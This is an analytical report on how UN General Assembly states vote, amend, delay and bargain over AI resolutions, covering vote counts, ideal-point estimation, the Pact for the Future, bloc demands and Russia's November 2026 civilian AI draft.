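The Assembly is usually said to adopt about 80% of its resolutions without a vote, but since 2025 votes have become more common in at least two of its committees. The table below counts a text only if states voted on the whole of it. The First Committee rows are tallies from Reaching Critical Will's 2025 list and its *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). The Second Committee rows cover single meetings.

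| Committee and date | Texts approved | Put to a vote |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2024 session | 77 | 43 |
| First Committee, 2025 session | 63 | 44 |
| Second Committee, one meeting in 2023 | 16 | 2 |
| Second Committee, one meeting in 2024 | 15 | 1 |
| Second Committee, first of two meetings in November 2026 | 12 | 9 |
| Second Committee, second of two meetings in November 2026 | 13 | 12 |

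In the First Committee, the share of texts put to a vote rose from 56% to 70% in 2025, but the number of votes hardly changed. The share rose mainly because the 2025 agenda was shorter and had fewer uncontested items. The UN's own count for 2025 is higher, at 49 of 63, because it includes five texts on which states voted only on individual paragraphs.

Tracking the same texts from one year to the next gives a better measure. Of the 22 texts that the First Committee adopted as a whole without a vote in 2024 and considered again in 2025, seven went to a vote the second time. The United States requested the vote on six of the seven, in one case together with Israel, and none of those six drew more than three no votes in the full Assembly. One of them, on preventing an arms race in outer space, passed by 177 votes to 2.

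The change is larger in the Second Committee. Fourteen of the 16 texts in the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 16 Resolutions, including on Achieving Gender Equality* passed by consensus in 2023, including the yearly resolution on information technology for development. At the 2024 meeting in the table, the committee voted only on the rural poverty text, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Draft Resolutions including on Eradicating Rural Poverty*. In 2025 the information technology resolution went to a vote and passed by 174 to 2, with the United States and Argentina against, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025).

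In November 2026 this committee held votes on 21 of 25 texts at two meetings. Across the whole 2024 session, the Assembly held recorded votes on only eight of the 39 resolutions that the committee sent it. Single meetings are a weak basis for a trend, since a chair may group difficult drafts together. The eighty-first session runs until September 2027, so there is no full-session figure yet.

An increase in votes can reflect one country's objections rather than wider disagreement among governments. At the first November meeting, the United States cast the only votes against texts on small island states, urban development, industrial cooperation, and agriculture and food security, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reported. The text on small islands passed by 182 votes to 1. A year or two earlier, a US delegate who disliked such a text might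 have let it pass and read out a statement instead. Governments were more divided on other items, such as the proposal for a new international economic order, which passed by 130 votes to 51.

If the United States will call a vote whatever a text contains, sponsors gain less by softening it. They can write for the next most reluctant government, as in the bargaining model when the least willing state stands aside, or for a large majority. That could lead to stronger resolutions on AI, but it would help less with a treaty, whose value depends on whether the United States joins.

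### What roll calls leave out

When the General Assembly adopts a text by consensus, the record does not show which states wanted it. In August 2025 the Assembly created the Scientific Panel without a vote. At the same meeting the United States requested a vote on another text, about UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was alone in opposing it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It was therefore willing to break consensus that day but did not do so over AI. Six months later it demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members and called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The August record does not show whether the US government disliked the Panel all along or hardened its position in between.

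Recorded votes are therefore a selected sample of the Assembly's decisions. A text reaches a vote only if a sponsor proposes it and pursues it through the negotiations, and a state then prefers a vote to giving way. Sponsors may never introduce a strict proposal because they expect it to fail, or may soften it until nobody objects. In both cases, the voting record doesn't show how governments would have voted on the stricter wording. After this selection, the AI table contains eight votes, six of them on weapons and none on the major civilian resolutions of 2024 and 2025.

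Governments also cast the same vote for different reasons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Ukraine supported the Scientific Panel but abstained because it objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated. On the Russian draft of November 2026, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural, while Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue.

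That draft also stated that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The Assembly had accepted the same language by consensus in the US-sponsored resolution of March 2024, so the 57 no votes do not show that states rejected it.

Absences and errors make vote counts a less precise measure of support. The vote on the Panel's members was 117 to 2 with 2 abstentions, which left 72 of the 193 member states with no recorded position. The 2024 text on military AI received 165 yes votes in committee and 159 in the Assembly in late December, when fewer delegations voted. Its yes votes rose to 167 in 2025, even though the United States had switched to no. Some delegates also vote incorrectly by mistake. In 2025 Grenada voted against a resolution on external debt and later told the secretariat that it had meant to vote in favour, but the official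 result still counts it as one of three opponents.

### Estimating positions from votes

Political scientists who study the Assembly usually don't compare raw vote counts. The standard method is ideal-point estimation, which gives each state a position on a line such that states with nearby positions tend to vote alike. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten published the most widely used version in 2017. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, sets out the equation and applies it to data up to 2025. For each state and each resolution, the model assumes a hidden score:

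score = β × θ + ε

Here θ is the state's position in that year, β measures how strongly the resolution separates states along the line, and ε is random error with a standard normal distribution. Two cut-off points turn the score into a yes, an abstention or a no. The computer searches for the values of θ, β and the cut-offs that best fit the votes.

Suppose a resolution has β = 1, and states vote yes if their score is below 0.5, abstain if it is between 0.5 and 1, and vote no if it is above 1. A state at θ = 0 has a 69% chance of voting yes and a 16% chance of voting no. A state at θ = 2 has a 7% chance of voting yes and an 84% chance of voting no. A state's vote on this resolution is therefore strong evidence of its position. If β were 0.1, the two states would have a 69% and a 62% chance of voting yes, so their votes would be very weak evidence of their positions.

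The method has to separate changes in governments' positions from changes in the agenda. If the Assembly takes up harsher texts one year, more states will vote no even if none has changed its position. Bailey and colleagues therefore treat resolutions that return year after year with nearly the same wording as fixed points. Chupilkin matched 1,360 such texts. The model also assumes that a state's position rarely changes much from one session to the next.

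The archive Chupilkin used holds 5,620 resolutions that the Assembly adopted by recorded vote in its regular sessions from 1946 to 2025. He kept the 5,555 on which states did not all vote the same way, which gave him 841,403 individual votes. Researchers usually interpret a state's position on the resulting line as its support for, or distance from, the US-led international order.

Chupilkin placed several language models on this line by asking them to vote on each resolution, and the results depended on how similarity was measured. By simple agreement, GPT-5's votes on resolutions since 2001 matched China's more closely than those of any other permanent member of the Security Council. GPT-5 voted yes on 97% of the resolutions and China on 85%. By ideal point, which gives more weight to the resolutions that divide states, GPT-5 was closest to Russia, at a distance of 0.25 units, and was 2.41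 units from the United States. The scale has a standard deviation of 1. Neither distance measures Russian or American views on AI.

Ideal points are difficult to use for predicting votes on AI, mainly because they reflect the issues the Assembly votes on most, including Palestinian self-determination, decolonisation, development and arms control. Eight votes on AI are far too few to estimate a state's position on AI separately. Because the method assumes that positions change gradually, it may also understate a sudden reversal, such as that of the US between 2024 and 2025.

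The method also uses only recorded votes. In *Consensus Voting and Similarity Measures in International Organizations* (2016), Frank Häge and Simon Hug pointed out that the share of Assembly decisions taken by vote has varied greatly over time, so measures based on votes alone can misrepresent how similar two governments are. They compiled a complete set of Assembly decisions, counted each consensus adoption as agreement among all states, and adjusted for the agreement expected by chance.

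If only recorded votes are counted, two countries can appear to agree more often even though neither has changed its position. As an invented example, suppose the Assembly adopts 100 resolutions, 80 of them by consensus, and Brazil and Kenya vote the same way on 5 of the other 20. Their agreement rate in recorded votes is 25%. The next year is the same, except that the United States demands a vote on 40 texts that would otherwise have passed by consensus, and votes no while Brazil and Kenya vote yes. Their agreement rate rises to 45 out of 60, or 75%. If consensus decisions count as agreement, the rate is 85% in both years.

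The correction is therefore useful for comparing 2024 with 2026, when the number of votes rose largely because of one state, but it works less well for that state itself. In the same example, suppose the United States also agrees with Brazil on 5 of the 20 contested texts each year. If consensus counts as agreement, their similarity falls from 85% to 45% when the United States starts calling votes. But if the United States had disliked the 40 newly contested texts all along, its true agreement with Brazil was also 45% in the first year, and the corrected measure was too high because it included texts the United States had opposed without calling a vote.

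## How do states amend, delay or block a text?

A government that wants to weaken a draft usually tries first in the informal talks, which have no published record. The Assembly's rules of procedure apply only to formal meetings, so they don't cover the tactics delegates use in these talks.

### Tactics in informal talks

The easiest tactic is to put square brackets around a phrase. A delegation can do this without allies and without giving a reason. Suppose a draft says that states should require "[independent] testing of frontier models [before release]". If time runs out and the sponsor keeps only the words outside the brackets, a developer could test its own model, even after release. But if a delegation brackets everything, others have a reason to bracket that delegation's priorities.

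A delegation can also insist on agreed language. This favours the status quo on a new subject such as frontier AI, because governments have so far accepted little wording on it that a sponsor could reuse. Other states can in turn hold the delegation's government to phrases it accepted in earlier years, though they do not always succeed. In a United Nations meeting record from 2023, a Swiss delegate regretted that states had refused to use the previous session's wording as a basis for compromise, even though it had passed by consensus. A delegation broke silence over the dispute.

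Qualifiers such as "where appropriate" keep a commitment in the text but let each government decide when it applies. Sponsors often accept them because the main verb stays. In December 2025 the Assembly urged states to strengthen their social policies "as appropriate", in a resolution that passed by 180 votes to 3, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. If a clause on testing frontier models included the same two words, a government could decide that testing was never appropriate. The qualifier later works against the state that asked for it, because its rivals can use the same exemption.

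A state that breaks silence reopens the text. Other states may then demand changes, and the first state can end up with a text it likes less. Breaking silence may also gain it nothing. Several delegations broke silence on the Pact for the Future in 2024, and the text went to the Assembly anyway.

A delegate can delay a text without objecting to it by saying that their capital has not sent instructions. This is often true, especially for small countries whose foreign ministries have nobody working on AI, so other delegations cannot easily call it obstruction. But a delegate without instructions cannot offer concessions, and the others may agree on the text before the capital replies.

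Consultations within a bloc can have a similar effect. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Economic and Financial Committee*, the European Union complained in 2025 that wording on a "level playing field" in trade had come back weaker from the Group of 77, although nobody had questioned it in the negotiating room.

### Formal tactics and their rules

After a sponsor submits a draft, opponents have to work within the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*. The full Assembly and its committees have parallel rules with different numbers. The rules in the table come from the 2025 edition.

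| Tactic | Rule in the full Assembly | Rule in committees | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | 78 and 90 | 120 and 130 | A defeat shows how little support it has |
| Separate vote on a paragraph | 89 | 129 | A majority can refuse the request |
| No-action motion | 74 | 116 | It can look like fear of a debate |
| Budget objection | 153 | 153 | It delays a text but does not defeat it |
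| Rival draft | 91 | 131 | It needs a majority of its own |
| Request for a recorded vote | 87 | 127 | It may show that the state is alone |

An amendment adds to, deletes from or revises part of a draft. States normally submit amendments in writing, in time for the secretariat to circulate them the day before the meeting. The presiding officer can make an exception and let a state propose an oral amendment from the floor. States vote on amendments before they vote on the draft, starting with the amendment furthest in substance from the original.

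A well-chosen amendment can weaken a text that would have passed unchanged. Suppose 150 states vote on a draft that tells governments to "require" testing of frontier models. Sixty-five want that verb, 45 prefer "encourage", and 40 want no paragraph on testing. If nobody proposes an amendment, the 45 will probably vote for "require" rather than lose the paragraph, and the draft passes by 110 to 40. If a state proposes "encourage", the 40 opponents join the 45, and the weaker verb wins by 85 to 65.

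Opponents can even amend a draft to criticize its sponsor, which cannot withdraw the draft once it has been amended or voting on it has started. In December 2025 the Assembly amended Russia's resolution against the glorification of Nazism to note "with alarm" that Russia had used the supposed elimination of neo-Nazism to justify its aggression against Ukraine.

Opponents of a paragraph can sometimes remove it through a separate vote when an amendment to delete it would fail. On important questions, the full Assembly's two-thirds requirement also applies to amendments and to paragraphs voted on separately. Suppose 90 states want to keep a paragraph on military AI and 60 want to remove it. An amendment to delete it fails with 40% of the vote. In a separate vote, the paragraph needs 100 of the 150 votes to stay, so its 90 supporters lose. They can prevent this by objecting to the separate vote,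 since a simple majority decides whether to hold one. In committees, where a simple majority decides everything, the two methods differ only in a tie, when the paragraph survives an amendment to delete it but is removed by a separate vote. None of the 14 separate votes on the 2025 military AI resolution removed any text.

A state can use a no-action motion to ask the meeting to stop considering a proposal, so that the proposal never comes to a vote. Formally, the motion is only to adjourn the debate. After its proposer speaks, two speakers may support the motion and two may oppose it, and the meeting then votes on it immediately. Sponsors can use the motion against a hostile amendment, meaning one that they do not accept and that would change their draft's purpose, and opponents can use it against the whole draft. If the motion fails, the proposal goes ahead, and the state that made the motion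 has shown that it lacks a majority.

Under Rule 79, a government that believes the Assembly has no authority to govern AI can also ask for a vote on whether the Assembly is competent to adopt a text. It would need a majority to win, and losing would confirm that the Assembly is competent.

States that object to a text on budget grounds rely on the Fifth Committee's review of spending and on a requirement that other committees attach the Secretary-General's cost estimate to any resolution that involves spending. A sponsor in a hurry can avoid the delay from these steps by dropping a proposed body or giving it no new money, so a cost objection can reduce an institution's powers even if nobody criticises its purpose.

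If two drafts deal with the same question, the Assembly normally votes on them in the order in which states submitted them, and after the first vote it can decide not to vote on the second. This favors the sponsor who submits first. Russia's November 2026 draft on civilian AI competed with an existing process rather than with another draft. EconoTimes reported that the European Union accused Russia of trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions there. Russia denied that the draft duplicated anything. Kommersant listed only four co-sponsors (Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua), but the draft won 79 votes.

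Any state can request a recorded vote, and nobody can refuse it. Even if the text passes, opponents can then cite the division, as the United Kingdom did after the vote on the Russian AI draft. Requesting a vote can leave a state visibly isolated, but this seems to deter the United States less than it once did. In December 2025, it alone voted against a resolution on disaster risk reduction that 181 states supported. The Assembly voted on all 41 of the Second Committee's resolutions that day. In the Third Committee, states had forced votes on 41 of 56 proposals that autumn, well above the usual third.

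### The Pact for the Future

World leaders met in New York on 22 September 2024 to adopt the Pact for the Future. The Global Digital Compact, annexed to the pact, provided for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The outcome was uncertain enough that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had three speeches ready, one for approval, one for rejection and one for an unclear result, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*.

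The Assembly had decided two years earlier that states should agree on the Pact "in advance by consensus". According to the official record of the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, argued that they had not done so. He complained that states had never negotiated the text paragraph by paragraph, and that the coordinators had decided alone what to include. Russia asked the Assembly to postpone adoption and continue the talks, and said it would otherwise propose an amendment to the Pact and its annexes.

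The amendment invoked the Charter's principle that the UN should not intervene in the internal affairs of states, emphasised that UN decisions belong to governments and called for less duplication of work. A summary by the United Nations (2024) described the effect as playing down the role of civil society and the private sector. Such a general clause could have weakened the AI provisions without mentioning them, because a government could have cited it to refuse outside scrutiny of a developer on its territory. It was also awkward to vote against because the principle is already in the Charter. Vershinin warned that anyone who put the amendment to a vote would be challenging the Charter.

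The Republic of the Congo, which chaired the African Group, then proposed that the Assembly take no decision on the amendment. The president treated this as a motion under rule 74. Mexico and Cameroon supported it, while Venezuela and Belarus opposed it. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, so the Assembly never voted on the amendment.

Before the final decision, the secretariat read out a statement estimating that several requests in the Pact would cost between $1.5 million and $1.8 million in 2025. It could not estimate the cost of the AI panel and dialogue because states had not yet decided how either would work. That vagueness made both harder to oppose on budget grounds but postponed the argument over their powers. The president then asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the Pact, nobody requested a vote, and it passed by consensus. The Russian state news agency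 TASS reported that Russia distanced itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact.

Russia had found almost no support beyond its co-sponsors. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), a reporting service that covers UN negotiations, lists them as Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. All of them except Venezuela, which has no recorded vote, joined Russia in opposing the motion. Sudan was the only other state to vote against it. China abstained, as did Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

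Mexico's speech helps explain the outcome. Its delegate said Mexico would also have liked to propose amendments on its own priorities but considered the text the best possible result. Many governments had presumably held back too, and reopening the Pact for Russia would have invited every other state to seek changes. Mexico also objected that nobody had raised the text of the amendment during the negotiations. Venezuela replied that the amendment's supporters had raised its substance and that others had ignored it.

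The motion also let governments avoid the question Russia wanted to raise, so a state that liked the principle of non-intervention could still vote against reopening the Pact. Because the African Group proposed the motion, Russia could less easily present the dispute as one between the West and developing countries. ABC News reported that Africa's 54 countries opposed the amendment, but they did not all support the motion. Algeria abstained, Sudan voted against it, and others, including Mali and Niger, did not vote.

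Russia had a reasonable procedural complaint, since the Assembly had promised a text "agreed in advance by consensus". Venezuela asked for legal guidance on what that phrase meant, but the president went straight to the vote. The Assembly's rules let the majority decide without Russia, whose objection would have stopped the Pact under strict consensus.

### When amendments reach a vote

In November 2026 the Second Committee rejected an amendment to its resolution on trade and development by 110 votes to 50, with 5 abstentions. According to EconoTimes, Ireland linked the amendment to disputed language on the EU's carbon border charge, which applies a carbon price to certain imports. The EU was probably trying to remove that language, as it had in 2025, when Denmark proposed on the EU's behalf to delete four paragraphs and said that three of them targeted the charge. The committee rejected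 the proposal by 103 votes to 54, with 2 abstentions. States had already voted in 2024 on an amendment to the same paragraphs, and the full Assembly rejected another amendment to the trade resolution in December 2025.

To win in 2026, the amendment's supporters would have had to persuade 31 of the 110 opponents to switch sides, which they could hardly have expected after the earlier defeats. A losing amendment still records that a state rejects the wording, which makes it harder for others to reuse that wording as agreed language. Proposing the amendment also risked little, because the trade resolution had already lost its consensus. But the supporters could not use it to extract concessions from a majority that knew it would win. The committee then approved the resolution by 134 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions.

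In 2023, African states proposed that the UN work towards a "framework convention" on international tax, which would be a binding treaty. The United Kingdom tried to reduce the text's legal force by deleting the word "convention", and argued that a "framework" could win consensus. The General Assembly's Second Committee rejected the change by 107 votes to 55, with 16 abstentions, and approved the original by 125 to 48, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions*. Switzerland warned that tax rules negotiated by majority might not be widely implemented. Sponsors of a resolution to start talks on a frontier AI treaty could likewise have to choose between keeping the word "convention" and winning consensus.

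Other amendments have succeeded or at least caused delay. At the same 2023 session, the Second Committee approved a resolution on gender equality after accepting an amendment from Egypt. In December 2025, an amendment to a resolution on the rights of persons with disabilities tied in the full Assembly, 74 to 74, with 18 abstentions. The rules provide for a second vote within 48 hours of a tie, but delegates began a long procedural argument and then postponed action by 76 votes to 75. The Assembly had adopted 20 of the Third Committee's 56 proposals by then. The other 36 had to wait, although dozens of them were unrelated to the amendment.

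Together with a rejected amendment on external debt from the same day, these cases make ten amendments between 2023 and 2026. Two passed, one tied, one never came to a vote and six failed. The paragraphs that the 2024 trade amendment targeted were in the resolution again a year later, so this count assumes that the amendment failed. These figures don't give a success rate, because press summaries and news reports tend to single out the most contested items. To calculate one, a researcher would need every amendment that states tabled over several years, in the Assembly or in the UN's 47-member Human Rights Council, including those they later withdrew, and would have to separate hostile amendments from corrections that the sponsor welcomed. Even a complete count would leave out amendments that states only threatened to table.

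### The effect of a threatened amendment

Suppose a sponsor has a text with a strictness of 8, and an opponent threatens an amendment that would cut it to 4. Both think the amendment has a 40% chance of passing. If it comes to a vote, the expected strictness is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4. A sponsor who cares only about strictness would accept any compromise above 6.4. If the sponsor also values consensus enough to give up 2 units of strictness to avoid a vote, it would accept anything above 4.4. The opponent may also want to avoid a vote, because a defeat would be embarrassing. If it would give up 1 unit to do so, it would accept anything up to 7.4. The two can therefore settle anywhere between 4.4 and 7.4 without tabling an amendment.

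A threat to force a vote on an amendment can work even if the amendment is very likely to fail. With a 10% chance of success, the expected strictness after a vote is 7.6, but a sponsor willing to give up 2 units of strictness for consensus would still accept a text of 5.6. Most of the concession then comes from the sponsor's desire for consensus. If the sponsor expects another state to demand a vote anyway, conceding is unlikely to secure consensus, and the threat becomes much less effective.

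Such a compromise is also fragile, because rule 80 lets any state reintroduce a motion that another has withdrawn. A sponsor who makes a concession to get an amendment withdrawn may therefore face the same amendment from another state.

Researchers can rarely observe these bargains. If a clause disappears between two drafts, the sponsor may have yielded to a threat, but it may also have changed its mind or found a mistake. For example, the observer for the Holy See welcomed the removal of "highly controversial elements" from the zero draft of the 2023 gender equality resolution, but did not say who had pushed for it. If sponsors leave a strict clause out of the zero draft because they expect objections, researchers who compare drafts will miss the dilution. Sponsors can also include clauses they never expected to keep and trade them away later, which makes the dilution look larger than it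 was.

Tabled amendments are a poor guide to the influence of amendments that states only threaten to table. If a threat is credible, the sponsor has a reason to settle before the meeting, so the amendments that reach a vote will include many that were never likely to pass. Even if few of them pass, threats could still have a large influence in the informal talks. To measure that influence, a researcher would need dated drafts that show who proposed each change, and interviews in which delegates from both sides explain why the sponsor accepted it.

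## Which groups of states bargain over AI, and what does each want?

Most governments negotiate General Assembly texts through a group that agrees on a position in advance and sends one delegate to defend it, so talks among 193 states may involve only a handful of speakers. On AI, four groups and three large powers matter most.

| Group or state | Main demand on AI | What it can offer |
|---|---|---|
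| Group of 77 and China (134 members) | Capacity, access to technology and a say in the rules | Votes, and acceptance of safety and human rights wording |
| African Group (54) | Infrastructure, skills and protection from harms that Africa already faces | 54 votes, when it holds together |
| European Union (27) | Human rights wording and respect for agreed procedures | Development aid and experience of regulating AI |
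| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Respect for existing mandates | Development aid and diplomatic support |
| United States | No international control over AI | Chips, computing power and leading models |
| China | A central role for the UN and open trade in AI technology | Training, infrastructure and leading models |
| Russia | Government control of the process, with weapons talks kept in the CCW | Little beyond its own vote and its willingness to sponsor texts |

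### The Group of 77 and the African Group

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group of 77 in 1964. It now has 134 members, enough for a two-thirds majority if they all vote the same way. Baumann, Novoselova and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group of 77 and Global Dialogue* that the group coordinates mostly in the Second and Fifth Committees. It is therefore better prepared to bargain over AI and development than over military AI, which belongs to the First Committee.

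The group decides by consensus, in consultations that members must attend in person, and many of their missions in New York are too small to take part effectively. According to Baumann and colleagues, this kind of group politics can reduce shared positions to the minimum that every member will accept. When a position was hard to agree on, it is also difficult to change in later talks with other states. A few confrontational governments, often called "radicals", have much more influence inside the group than outside it.

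A text on frontier AI would thus have to survive consensus twice. Suppose 133 members of the group would accept a strictness of 8, but one rejects anything above 2. If the group insists on a common position, its negotiator cannot offer more than 2, even though the Assembly could pass a stricter text by vote. Members can avoid this by acting without the group. African states did so in 2023, when they proposed a tax convention without an agreed group position and relied on other members to support them after they had submitted it.

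The group's demands on AI reflect how little of the technology its members control. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, while the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. Poorer countries often have to use systems that foreign companies trained on foreign data, under standards that other governments set. They therefore ask for computing infrastructure, training, and a seat where states discuss the rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the Scientific Panel as an answer to the last demand, saying it would let states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

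In the UN General Assembly's general debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said in closing that many speakers had treated AI as a question of governance. Rahman wanted that governance to address developing countries' needs and prevent a new divide. The count shows that concern about AI is widespread, but it doesn't measure how many delegations mentioned frontier risks.

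The African Group has the most developed regional position within the Group of 77. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, which Okolo and Raji describe as non-binding guidance. Its authors sorted the risks into four kinds:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and the water that data centres use
- system-level risks, such as bias and failures of data protection
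- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, including misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge

Loss of human control and AI help with mass-casualty weapons are not among these headings. An African negotiator can therefore draw on the strategy for agreed positions on skills, infrastructure and data protection, but would find much less in it to support a frontier-risk commitment.

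### Capacity in exchange for safety wording

In March 2024 the United States sponsored a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that shows the usual exchange. The text included human rights wording and also recognised developing countries' need for help in closing digital divides. More than 120 other states backed it, as UN News reported, and many of them were developing countries.

In July China sponsored resolution 78/311 on international cooperation in building AI capacity, which reversed the emphasis of the American resolution. Most of it concerned helping developing countries through training, shared knowledge and technical assistance. But it kept the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and, like the American text, covered only non-military AI. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, including the United States.

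Each side could accept the other's text because it contained something for both. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that documents from several international forums also usually pair a passage on AI's opportunities with one on its risks. Developing countries can later quote the sentence on capacity, and European countries can quote the one on rights.

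China also gained something more specific, which is wording it can cite against American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. In resolution 78/311, the Assembly called for a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. The resolution does not mention the chip restrictions or oblige the United States to lift them.

Both sides gave up very little in the exchange. Resolution 78/311 created no fund for AI capacity, and the American text did not oblige any developer to test a model. To win a binding duty to test frontier models, its sponsors would probably have to offer more than a paragraph on training courses, perhaps guaranteed computing time or money. The United States could make such a bargain but no longer wants to, and the governments that care most about rights and safety wording, mainly in Europe, have far less computing power to offer than it does.

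### The European Union and its partners

The European Union has a detailed AI law, the AI Act, and at the UN it has mainly pressed for human rights wording and a risk-based approach. Its 27 members hold only 14% of the votes in the General Assembly. *Communicative Power Europe?*, an article on how the EU copes with opposition in international negotiations, notes that it often faces much larger groups there, especially the Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement. Taking a common position gives the EU more leverage, but it still has to win over developing countries, usually by agreeing to language on development.

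Canada, Australia and New Zealand often speak together at the UN. They said their objections to Russia's draft were mainly procedural, which suggests they would consider similar content from a process they had agreed to. The EU also defended agreed procedures, so the two groups are natural partners on civilian AI. Together they have 30 votes, far short of a majority.

### China and Russia

China works with the Group of 77 under the joint name "Group of 77 and China". According to Baumann and colleagues, over the past decade China has gone from a silent observer to something like the group's "big brother". Its interests on AI differ from those of most members because it has frontier developers and they do not. It can lead the group on capacity-building without giving up much, but strict limits on frontier models would apply to Chinese companies. China therefore has a reason to keep the group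 focused on access.

China is also building an alternative to the UN bodies. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Russian state news site Vesti reported in November 2026 that an agreement to create it was in place. If developing countries can get training and technology there, they will have less need to accept other states' conditions in the Assembly.

Russia treats military and civilian AI differently. In November 2024 it voted against Austria's text on autonomous weapons and against ten of its paragraphs, and abstained on the other paragraphs put to a separate vote. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the draft's goal unacceptable. On civilian AI, Russia asked the Assembly two years later to confirm that the UN had the central coordinating role. Both positions suit its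 interests because it can block decisions on weapons in the CCW, while in the Assembly it can sponsor a text and seek votes from developing countries.

### The United States, from sponsor to opponent

In 2024, under President Biden, the United States sponsored or supported all the main AI resolutions in the Assembly. In August 2025, under President Trump, it let the resolution on the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue pass without a vote, but in September the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

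It soon voted in line with that position, opposing the military AI text in late 2025 and, in 2026, both the appointment of the Scientific Panel's members and Russia's draft.

The 2024 and 2025 resolutions on military AI were similar and both modest, which suggests that the US government changed more than the texts did. Klare also sees the influence of technology executives who regard even mild international controls as a threat to developing advanced AI. The votes do not show whether Washington would reject an agreement outside the UN, or one that it had written itself. But at the UN, Washington once gave other states a reason to accept safety wording, and it no longer asks for that wording.

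### The vote on Russia's draft

Russia presented its November 2026 draft as a show of support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI said the draft was meant to review their first year in an intergovernmental format and confirm that member states backed them. Its 13 paragraphs covered only non-military AI. They included the familiar human rights wording and stressed technology transfer, linguistic and cultural diversity, and "digital sovereignty", which usually means a government's control over the data and technology on its territory.

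Russia made concessions before the vote. Its deputy permanent representative, Dmitry Chumakov, said delegations had complained of parallel negotiations, selective quotation from the Dialogue co-chairs' summary, and too much attention to open-source technology. According to RAPSI, he said Russia had removed the most problematic provisions and taken up proposals from several regional groups. The concessions did not produce consensus, and the Second Committee passed the draft by 79 votes to 57.

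The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It may have meant the passages on open-source AI, which Chumakov had listed among the disputed points. Anyone can download and modify an open-source model, so such models appeal to countries that cannot afford to train their own. Companies that sell access to closed models, including several leading American developers, would not welcome a UN preference for open-source ones.

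Ireland, speaking for the European Union, raised a different objection, that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions there began. EconoTimes did not identify the commitment or the process. The process may be the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. If so, wording adopted in 2026 could reappear in that review as agreed language, although a divided vote would have weakened its authority.

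Canada, Australia and New Zealand raised procedural objections, and the United Kingdom pointed out that the vote showed a lack of consensus. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted no. If the other EU members voted as Ireland did, these eight states, the United States and the 27 EU members account for 36 of the 57 no votes.

Cuba supported the draft and said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI, using it and setting its rules. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar also voted yes, according to TASS. Mexico also voted yes but called for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia agreed that poorer countries should take part in the Dialogue but abstained because nobody had secured the money for them to attend the second Dialogue.

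Many developing countries did not support the draft. Russia, Belarus and Mexico voted yes but are not in the Group of 77, so at most 76 of the 79 yes votes came from the group. More than 50 of its members abstained, voted no or did not vote. The Russian diplomat Chumakov blamed the division on Western governments. He said in Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that they had used various pretexts to delay decisions, particularly on technology sharing and development assistance. Some Western governments may well have disliked the draft's passages on those subjects.

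Russia's draft divided states that supported the Panel and the Dialogue because it did more than express support. Governments had already agreed in 2025 what the two bodies would do and how they would report. A new text that selected some of the Dialogue's results could give those results a status that the co-chairs' summary lacked, because governments had not negotiated the summary line by line. A state could therefore want the Dialogue to succeed and still vote against Russia's account of it. The United States had already opposed the Panel itself.

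The sponsor probably mattered too. A year earlier, the same committee had approved its yearly text on information technology for development by 174 votes to 2. The United Nations record lists a vice-chair of the committee as that text's main sponsor, whereas Russia's four co-sponsors all had close political ties to Russia. The two texts also differed in content, so the gap of 95 yes votes does not measure the effect of sponsorship. The earlier vote shows that most states will support a text on digital development when its sponsor and process are acceptable to them.

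### Bargaining power inside the Assembly

Every member state has one vote, but some have far more negotiators than others. The UN Charter limits a delegation to five representatives, but the General Assembly's rules also allow five alternates and as many advisers as the state needs. *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?*, a study of delegations from 1993 to 2016, notes that some countries send hundreds of people and others only a handful. A committee can run several negotiations at once, so a small mission has to miss many of them.

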